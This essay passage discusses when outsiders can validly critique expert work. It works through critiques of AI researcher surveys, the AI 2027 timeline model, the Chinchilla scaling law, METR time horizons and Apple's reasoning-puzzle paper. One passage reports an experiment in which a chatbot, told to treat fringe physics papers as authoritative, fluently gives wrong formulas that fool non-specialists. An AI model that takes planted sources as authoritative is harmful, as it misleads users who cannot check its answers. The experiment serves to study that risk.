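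That requirement matters more for some objections than for others. In the dispute over public debt, an outsider could calculate the average growth rate with either set of weights, but might not know that economists had good reasons for each. Calling equal weighting a blunder therefore required more caution than correcting the product of 60 and 7,000, which has only one right answer.

The second premise is also true, as the p-value of 1.2 showed. But few questions are this simple, and even those easily lead to larger ones. An outsider may need only a calculator to tell that a figure is wrong, but will usually need more to judge whether the error matters.

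On the simple questions, the critic can also explain why an error has survived, which Ballantyne would ask of anyone with conclusive evidence. Often the reason is that nobody has checked, and even readers who look for contradictions miss most of them.

### Knowing which questions are purely mathematical

To use this argument, a critic must know which questions the report and mathematics alone can answer. Critics often get this wrong. Brown and Heathers did so when they misread a scale, and statcheck wrongly flagged errors in Schmidt's paper because it did not allow for a reporting convention.

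Ballantyne cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know. He predicts that many trespassers will be unaware of their poor judgement. A content-neutral critic is better protected, because they can check the calculation itself, but they may not know about a convention that changes what the numbers mean.

Suppose a critic makes 100 objections that seem purely mathematical. Of these, 90 really are, and the critic is right about 98 per cent of them. The other 10 depend on some fact about the field that the critic has overlooked, and the critic is right about only 30 per cent of those. On average, the critic will be right about 91 of the 100 objections. If 40 of the objections depended on overlooked facts, that number would fall to about 71. Checking the arithmetic more carefully would hardly help, because most of the mistakes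 come from treating objections that depend on the field as purely mathematical.

An outsider can reduce these mistakes by writing out every step of the objection and noting each step's source. A step that came from neither the report nor mathematics, such as "nobody would answer in fractions of an inch", is an assumption about the subject. It also helps to imagine the same numbers in a study of something else, such as the 40 litres of milk. If the objection then fails, it relies on some fact about the original subject.

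Neither check would have revealed the convention in Schmidt's paper, because someone who had never heard of it would have seen nothing missing from the calculation. An outsider can then only ask the authors, or someone else who reports such results.

### Fields that overlap and fields that close ranks

Fields often overlap, though Ballantyne compares them to private property. A reply to him known as "epistemic neighborliness" holds that competence in one field can include some competence in a neighboring one, and that authority depends on how much the two overlap on the problem at hand. For example, a researcher who runs surveys of drinking may know a great deal about how people understate what they consume, so it would be odd to call them a trespasser for asking about the diet questionnaires.

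Ballantyne could accept this, because a field, as he defines it, can cover just a few questions. The survey researcher may count as an expert on why people give false answers, though not on nutrition. But an overlap can also mislead, because a researcher who knows how people understate their drinking doesn't necessarily know whether eight weeks of healthy breakfasts make them understate their snacks.

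The economics writer Noah Smith gives a more hostile reply in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, where he asks who decides that someone is a trespasser. In practice, a field's members recognise one another as experts and deny outsiders the right to judge them. Smith thinks this often works well but can also protect people who lack the expertise they claim, whom he calls epistemic squatters. His examples are string theorists who repeatedly promised that their theory would be testable, and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to reality.

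Smith also complains that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of outside criticism. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci challenged official advice on masks, and health authorities later accepted that she was right. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) similarly argues that some significant scientific discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers. These examples show that outsiders can be right, but they don't show how often. Smith acknowledges that other outsiders did harm during the pandemic by spreading anti-vaccine messages.

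He also cites an experiment in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. This is a good reason to ask outsiders for ideas, but weaker evidence that they make good critics, because a novel objection can easily be wrong and Ballantyne already allows outsiders to investigate.

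Smith's complaint has little force against checks of arithmetic, since 60 times 7,000 is 420,000, not 42,000, in every field. It matters more when a critic says that experts agree only because they are protecting one another. Levy points out that agreement counts for less when experts copy one another, but that scientists also have to rely on one another to do their work. How much they should do so varies between and within fields. An outsider may therefore see that all the experts in a field cite the same people but be unable to tell whether these experts are protecting one another or have learned whom to trust.

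Smith notes that most of the successful critics of string theory and of the macroeconomists came from adjacent fields. They knew more than an ordinary outsider but depended less than an insider on the approval of the people they criticised.

### Believing and asserting

Ballantyne's principle guides people who recognise that they have trespassed. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), Joshua DiPaolo asks for an account that also covers people who never recognise it, and that explains why it matters that they are experts. This is a reason to separate believing something from asserting it. A statistician who privately doubts that fibre works may be reasoning badly, but misleads nobody else. If the same person announces as a professor of statistics that fibre does not work, readers may take the professorship as evidence about nutrition.

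Adding "I'm not a nutritionist" may not solve this, because "I'm not a nutritionist, but fibre doesn't work" still asserts that fibre doesn't work. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses must avoid trespassing, and that merely saying they are not speaking as experts on some point is not enough. A conditional critique is safer than a disclaimer. For example, "If both groups misreport by the same amount, the gap between them is correct" makes no claim about how people misreport.

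### Fluency without practice

Outsiders can also become fluent in the language of a field by spending a long time in conversation with the people who do its work. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this fluency *interactional expertise*. People who do the field's work normally have it too, and Collins and Evans think peer review would be impossible without it.

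Harry Collins learned to discuss gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space, among physicists who were trying to detect them. After nearly a decade with these physicists, he passed a test in which judges compared his written answers with a physicist's. The test excluded mathematical questions, so his abilities were almost the opposite of those of a statistician who can check a field's calculations but cannot follow its conversations.

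In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the project was ready to build its large instruments. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the required level. The new instruments would be 4 kilometres long, and the extra length would make them a hundred times more sensitive. Any outsider can check that 4 kilometres is a hundred times 40 metres.

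Collins, drawing on the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used power-recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument. It had not, although the large instruments would. Barish agreed that the change could introduce new noise, but considered this an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one. Collins had found an assumption behind the scaling argument that he could not have found by checking the arithmetic.

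He invited readers of the exchange to guess his question before they reached it. Those who couldn't, he said, understood less than he did, even if his clear explanations had made them feel otherwise. A critic who has read one good introduction to a field may likewise overestimate their understanding of it.

Collins thought that his fluency did not justify his making technical contributions to physics, mainly because he belonged to the field as an observer. He later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself and got into another heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call this attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided". Interactional expertise seems to help an outsider ask better questions and understand the answers, but it does not guarantee that the outsider can do the work.

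Few critics can spend ten years with the people they criticise, so some will ask an AI model for the field's view instead. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that language models have never had the long face-to-face contact with experts through which scientists learn what not to read. This lack usually does little harm, because mainstream science dominates online material about technical subjects.

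To show how a chatbot could go wrong, researchers gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers on the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. They then asked both this version and the ordinary one whether a closed mathematical formula gives the constant. The ordinary version answered that no valid formula exists, and two physicists scored its answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The altered version offered several formulas, and both physicists gave it 0. Its answers were fluent and detailed, so a non-specialist would probably not have noticed the difference. The researchers used GPT-5.1, which newer models have overtaken, but a more capable model could follow the same instructions.

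### What each level of knowledge licenses

How much a critic may say depends on what the critic knows about the particular point.

| What the critic offers | What it requires | Example from the breakfast study |
|---|---|---|
| A question | Having read the report | Did all 40 people answer the question about snacks? |
| A conditional critique | Logic or mathematics | If all 40 answered, 34 per cent is impossible |
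| An error claim | Good reason to think the condition holds | All 40 answered, so the report contains a mistake |
| A support claim | Knowing which facts the team's inference depends on, and whether they hold | The team never compared the groups, so the trial does not show that the breakfast works |
| A rival conclusion | The field's other evidence and the skill to weigh it | High-fibre breakfasts do not make people eat less |

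A critic can make stronger claims on some points than on others. A statistician who knows how the team assigned people to groups can say that the missing comparison leaves the conclusion unsupported. The same statistician may only be able to ask a question or offer a conditional criticism about the questionnaires.

Asking a question requires the least knowledge, but its wording can imply more than the critic knows. A critic who asks "How many people answered?" is requesting a number, but "Did the team make up the answers?" suggests misconduct, so a critic should have a reason to suspect misconduct before asking that in public.

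A rival conclusion usually requires the most knowledge because the critic has to weigh all the evidence, as the original researchers should have done. But some rival conclusions are simple. Correcting the percentage in the black-plastic study requires only the two numbers being compared, as long as the critic does not also say how much of the chemical people take in.

To move up a level, a critic can get help from an insider. Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions involves trespassing, and suggests that we should never trespass alone. He compares working with a colleague from the other field to having an *easement*, a legal right to cross someone else's land. If the colleague checks the critic's answer and thinks it sounds right, the critic has more reason to believe it.

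How much an outside critic learns from consulting a colleague in the field depends on the colleague. Suppose that 60 per cent of the critic's objections are sound, and that an insider endorses 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the others. An endorsement then raises the chance that an objection is sound from 60 to 82 per cent, and a rejection lowers it to about 18. An insider who endorses everything gives the critic no information. Ballantyne acknowledges that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a colleague represents the field's evidence well. It is therefore better to consult someone who did not already share the critic's doubts, and to ask about a specific condition, such as whether people misreport more after changing their diet, rather than whether the critic is right.

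A critic can also show a draft to the study's authors, who may be the only people who know how many participants answered a question or which correction was applied to a p-value. But they have an interest in defending their work, so the critic should separate the facts they supply from their opinion of how much a mistake matters. If they do not reply, the critic can publish the conditional critique and state which condition nobody has confirmed.

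## Outside critiques of AI surveys and extrapolations

Forecasts about AI attract many outside critics, who can check much of the work themselves because forecasters often publish their questions, data and code. Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, and others extend a measured trend into the future. Critics have found faults in both kinds that an outsider can judge, and possible faults that only people who know AI can assess.

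### Tasks and occupations

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024, and describes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A much-discussed objection concerns the previous round, in 2023, which had 2,778 respondents.

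Those respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave the same chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later.

Any reader can see the gap and, with a little logic, object to it. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 50 per cent date for occupations then cannot be later than the one for tasks.

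Judging whether the two questions mean the same thing takes close reading. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, attributes the gap to a change of wording. Connacher Murphy, a researcher at the institute, replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. Being a nurse, for example, may involve earning patients' trust, which a respondent might not count as a task. Respondents may also have included the extra time employers would take to adopt the machines, although "automatable" refers only to what is possible.

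Even a critic who thinks occupations are just tasks can conclude only that at least one of the dates is wrong. Both dates had also moved earlier since the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

Readers have also suspected a contradiction in the survey's answers about AI disasters. One commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* argued that the answers were consistent if some respondents thought it would be good for humans to lose power. The commenter then admitted misreading which questions were at issue, and found that one question covered only the next 100 years, which explained part of the difference. A disaster is at least as likely to happen at some time as within 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* relies on the same rule when it compares four versions of the question about extinction or something similar. The median answer was 5 per cent for three versions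 and 10 per cent for the fourth.

### The researchers who did not reply

About 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If we treat the 50 per cent for 2047 as the average of their own probabilities, Manski's bounds put the average for everyone invited between 7.5 and 92.5 per cent. The date at which the average reaches 50 per cent has no useful bounds. It could be next year, if the other 85 per cent of researchers were certain that such machines would arrive then, or never, if they were certain that such machines would never arrive.

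AI Impacts checked whether some groups were more likely to respond, and found that most responded at similar rates. This makes some kinds of selection bias less likely, but the check covers only what AI Impacts could find out about people who never replied, which doesn't include their opinions about AI. Researchers who find such questions silly may delete the email, while those who are most worried may be glad to answer. People who work in the field may know which effect is stronger, but following up with a random sample of non-respondents would be a better way to tell.

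### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 per cent chance of the slow one, although it had not asked for probabilities.

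Bouchard objected that these are different quantities. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30, and so should someone who is 99 per cent sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

The two quantities can be equal. Suppose the panel is certain to vote unanimously in 2030, and a forecaster thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that it will choose "rapid". The expected share for "rapid", averaged over the possible outcomes, is then also 23 per cent. But a forecaster who reports the single most likely share would answer zero. A critic can see without knowing about AI that the conversion depends on how the panel will vote and how people read the question.

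Murphy defended the question, partly because it lets the institute reward accurate answers. The institute nevertheless changed its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard gives much of the credit to another outside critic, who writes as titotal.

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed far too much progress and might push people's answers upward. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Judging this dispute requires knowledge of AI, and on software the evidence now favours Murphy. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that one model had an even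 chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, but the software part of the scenario no longer looks extreme.

### Whether experts can forecast AI

A well-worded survey that everyone answered would still measure only what researchers believe. Anyone can score their short-term forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The experts seem to have expected that score years too late, though later scores could be lower because the test's problems change over time.

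Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses such forecasts and argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

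An outsider can score forecasts of test results, but needs to know what the tests measure to judge what a bad forecast implies about a date such as 2047. Epoch AI points out that people who expect AI to match humans late may doubt that test scores measure progress towards that point, rather than expect low scores. Such a person could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about the date, or predict the scores badly and be right about the date.

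### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Alongside it, the group published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineers at the leading AI company do, but faster and more cheaply.

One version of the model extends a trend in METR's *time horizon*, which is the time a person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. The modellers used a success rate of 80 per cent and a starting horizon of 15 minutes.

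titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique that June. titotal claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise, and promised to "stay in my lane". Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, checked the critique for factual errors.

The modellers gave 45 per cent weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the total time for endlessly many doublings is a geometric series:

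T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀/α

Here that is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months.

| Doublings | Months taken | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 29 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 262,000 hours |
| 30 | 43 | 268 million hours |
| Endlessly many | 45 | Infinite |

The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. On this curve, those doublings would take 44 months, and the AI would pass every finite task length in the following month.

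Anyone who can sum a geometric series can check this, but people had missed it. *The practical value of flawed models* had already used the modellers' code and set the probability of this kind of growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was.

The formula also shows which inputs matter. The modellers' 80 per cent range for the first doubling, from 2.5 to 9 months, puts the infinite horizon anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. They gave no range for α, but changing it from 10 to 5 per cent would delay the infinite horizon to 90 months, and changing it to 15 per cent would bring it forward to 30.

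METR's data could not determine the right value. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 models that METR had measured, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve had reached infinity and the other only a few months. METR (2026) later made a similar point about the group's forecasts, which depend heavily on how quickly the doublings speed up, though there is little data on this.

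### What the modellers conceded

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and more fully in December 2025. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts the sum of the series but denies that it discredits the curve. The modellers think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

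On their view, if the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one before took 5, the one before that about 5.6, and so on. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 163 years to reach 15 minutes, which removes the absurdity. The reply is logically sound, but it depends on a claim about how AI improves that the series can neither support nor refute.

The modellers had no such answer to an objection about their code. The model assumed that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once there are superhuman coders. titotal ran this part backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. One of the modellers had estimated a speed-up of 3 to 30 per cent for 2022 to 2024.

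The cause was a bug. For the point halfway to superhuman coders, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the amounts by which the factors exceed 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date for superhuman coders about nine months later.

The modellers also withdrew their argument that progress was speeding up, which they had based on the fact that companies now seemed to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that a shrinking delay means progress is slower than it looks from release dates. If two models finish training 12 months apart, and the company releases the first after 7 months and the second after 1, their release dates are only 6 months apart. Progress then looks twice as fast as it was.

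The corrections, along with points from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the modellers' own fixes, moved the median date for superhuman coders under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of such coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent, which the modellers could still call a serious possibility. They paid both critics $500.

titotal made a mistake too, accusing the modellers of leaving a key input out of their write-up. It was in a table, and titotal apologised for having called the omission a falsehood.

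### Whether long tasks get easier

The modellers expected faster doublings mainly because, they suggested, going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long ones. A reader can confirm that this roughly matches their curve, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but the curve is reliable only if the suggestion is right.

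titotal doubted it, because AI models learn from examples, and there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Having never worked in an AI laboratory, titotal told readers "don't take my word on this one". *Response to titotal's critique* argues that all long projects need much the same skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that acquires these skills should improve at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge.

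Lifland's own programming experience suggested that the effect would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks or months, though he did not consider this very strong evidence. Lifland knows more about the subject than titotal, but neither had measurements of how AI models learn to do month-long projects. The modellers later gave faster doublings more weight than before.

### The forecasts shorten again

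The corrections did not settle when such AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. Lifland's moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections, and to 2035 by November. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to 2030 over the same months.

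In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" then moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagreed strongly about whether time horizons would start doubling faster. The three now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies.

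In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in November 2026. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which fits 2 raised to the power 0.8, or 1.74. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029.

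titotal's proof about the 45-month limit has no bearing on this evidence. Anyone who took the critique to show that AI would progress slowly had drawn too much from it. The new evidence also counted against the group's own model, but in the opposite direction from titotal's corrections: the fastest version, published less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November.

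An outsider can check the exponent but not METR's estimate, which depends on what happens inside Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall factor from 1.3 to 3. By the same calculation, the part due to AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.4.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Extrapolations of a different kind guide how companies train AI models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training data. They advised increasing both at the same rate, which in practice meant about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. They used this ratio to train a model called Chinchilla, and the scaling law is named after it.

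In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked one of the three methods Hoffmann's team used to derive the scaling law. They worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, so they were hardly outsiders, but their main objection requires only a knowledge of statistics. Hoffmann's team had estimated how fast the best model size grows with computing power, and reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent.

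Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. These gave an interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times wider than the original. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of observations, so making it 50 times narrower would take 2,500 times as many training runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann's team had probably carried out fewer than 500.

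The critique itself contains an arithmetic error. It gives 240 × 2116 as 600,000, but the product is 507,840; 240 × 2500 is 600,000. The 2116 is 46 squared, and 46 is roughly the ratio of the two widths before rounding, so the error seems to come from mixing a rounded figure with an unrounded one. It doesn't affect the critique's conclusion, because either total is at least a thousand times too high.

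This critique assumed that each training run supplied one observation, as Hoffmann's team had said, and not hundreds of measurements taken during the run. On that assumption, the interval had to be wrong, but statistics alone could not show why.

One of the original authors explained that the team's program, which searched for the best-fitting curve by small adjustments, had stopped too early because of a scaling mistake. The team had calculated the interval by repeating this search on many reshuffled versions of the data. Each search stopped close to where it had started, so the results hardly differed and the interval was far too narrow.

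The same mistake had damaged the main estimates. The published curve implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla. The corrected curve gives about 20. The flaw was serious, but fixing it made the main advice more credible, because all three methods now agreed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found a lower ratio to be best when the training data are of higher quality, so deciding whether a company should follow the advice requires judging the quality of its data, which takes experience of training models.

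### Reanalysing METR's time horizons

Statisticians as well as forecasters have taken an interest in METR's data. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and fits an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

*How to game the METR plot* calls the choice of curve a bit suspicious, says the writer is not a statistician, and invites people with more experience to examine it. METR tried about ten alternative curves in March 2026. For recent models, reasonable ones lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

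METR also found that, with its usual curve, a better performance can produce a worse score. When it altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, which stretches it towards longer tasks, and removing those failures makes it steeper. METR had recently corrected a modelling mistake that also made the curves too shallow, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

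*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted in 2026, tested whether the trend over time could support a long-range forecast. It fitted four growth curves, which matched the data about equally well. The 50 per cent horizon reaches 125 years in about mid-2032 with steady doubling, in late 2029 with one form of accelerating growth, and almost never with growth that levels off. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, like the one titotal criticised. The data barely changed the starting assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

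A second claim was that METR's 80 per cent horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 97 per cent of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80 per cent on an average one and 35 per cent on a hard one. Its success rate on a task picked at random from the three is only about 71 per cent. The author thought that METR had reported the success rate on a task of average difficulty, when users need the rate on a task picked at random.

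People who work with METR replied that its curve uses every attempt at every task of a given length, including hard ones, so its figure is closer to the second kind. The author admitted describing the method wrongly, but thought METR's figure didn't exactly fit either kind.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis got horizons ten times shorter. For many tasks, nobody had timed a person finishing the work, so METR had used an estimate. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had real timings. One likely reason for the different results is that the reanalysis treated timed and estimated lengths alike, which made equally long tasks seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. The data file labels which lengths are estimates, but an outsider has to know what the label means and how rough the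 estimates are. METR calculates that 80 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Errors of this size matter less to forecasts than they seem to. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as the reanalysis found, shortening them all by 35 per cent delays every predicted date by less than three months, and dividing them by ten delays it by about 14 months. An error that affects new models more than old ones is worse, because it also changes the speed of the trend. Correcting METR's modelling mistake did affect the newest models more. Even so, *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task difficulty from AI models' performance on several tests, also found steady doubling, about every six months.

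METR thinks its choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than its choice of curve. Leaving out its public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Most of the alternatives give estimates within METR's published intervals, which often extend to half or double METR's own estimate.

The tasks also limit what a long horizon would mean. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves a conversation with a person. METR therefore cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do someone's job alone for three years or would need regular feedback from a manager.

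## Outside critiques of AI evaluations

METR's critics argued mainly about how to turn a model's successes and failures into a time horizon. But the record of failures can itself be misleading if some tasks are impossible or the answer key is wrong. Critics have found both faults in well-known tests of AI models.

### Puzzles with no solution

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-publicised paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. These models write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces. Past a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero, and the researchers suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

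In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The team used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more.

*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) gives the smallest boat that can get each number of pairs across. Up to three pairs need a boat that holds two, four or five pairs need one that holds three, and six or more need one that holds four. The boat in Apple's test was too small for every puzzle with six or more pairs, so those puzzles were impossible and the models scored zero on them whatever they wrote.

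Efimova's proof lists every arrangement that the travellers can reach from the start and shows that the finish is not among them. The reason is easy to see with six pairs and a boat that holds three people. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The travellers can get at most three pairs to the far bank before someone has to row back. Then either one pair returns, which leaves two, or all the agents there do, because any other choice would leave an actor with other agents but without their own. So when the boat is back at the start, at most two complete pairs are across and at least four agents are still waiting. To get further, all the waiting agents would have to cross in one trip, but the boat holds only three people.

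With five pairs, only three agents are waiting, and they just fit. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross, because two pairs can go over and one can come back.

This argument does not concern AI, so someone who had never used a language model could have found the flaw. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed it out that same month. Alex Lawsen worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, according to RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back*, and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the comment was meant as obvious satire. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an error-ridden joke. The comment did contain errors, but its claim that the river-crossing puzzles are impossible is correct.

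### The errors in the comment

The errors concerned another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs. Lawsen argued that the models failed because they reached Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens.

The first version of the comment assumed that models had to rewrite the complete list of moves at every step, in which case the token limit would allow only six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that the models wrote the final list only once. Lawsen corrected this and also admitted stating 5 tokens per move but calculating with 10. At 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. The limit leaves room for 12 discs, but most models had failed before nine.

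Lawsen kept the conclusion but gave a new reason, that models choose to stop early because the answer is getting long. One model had written that it would stop for this reason. But Apple's team reported that with eight discs the first mistake typically came within about the first 50 moves, and a model that had only stopped early would have left the list unfinished, not made an illegal move.

Lawsen's critique was right on the points that required no knowledge of the subject, but its claims that depended on how models write their answers were wrong at first and doubtful after correction.

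### What the impossible puzzles left open

In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that these need a larger boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They replied that their finding stood because most models already failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. One model typically made its first mistake at about the fourth move.

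This reply is correct but limited. The critique showed that the zeros for six or more pairs are not evidence about the models' ability, but it did not affect the results for three to five pairs or for the other puzzles. Lawsen also claimed that models had lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gave no example of a model that had recognised this.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the river-crossing test using only solvable puzzles. They gave each one to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It did worst with four and five pairs and a three-person boat.

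Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a model only has to repeat "two pairs over, one pair back" until everyone has crossed, which takes 197 trips. But the result shows that the number of pairs, which Apple's team used to control difficulty, is a poor measure of it. The success with three pairs does not show that Apple's figures were wrong, because it came from a different model.

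The same researchers gave Gemini the Tower of Hanoi in short instalments, so that no single answer was long. Gemini still began to fail at about eight discs, which suggests that lack of room for a long answer was not the whole problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models only on that puzzle, partly because it has a solution at every size.

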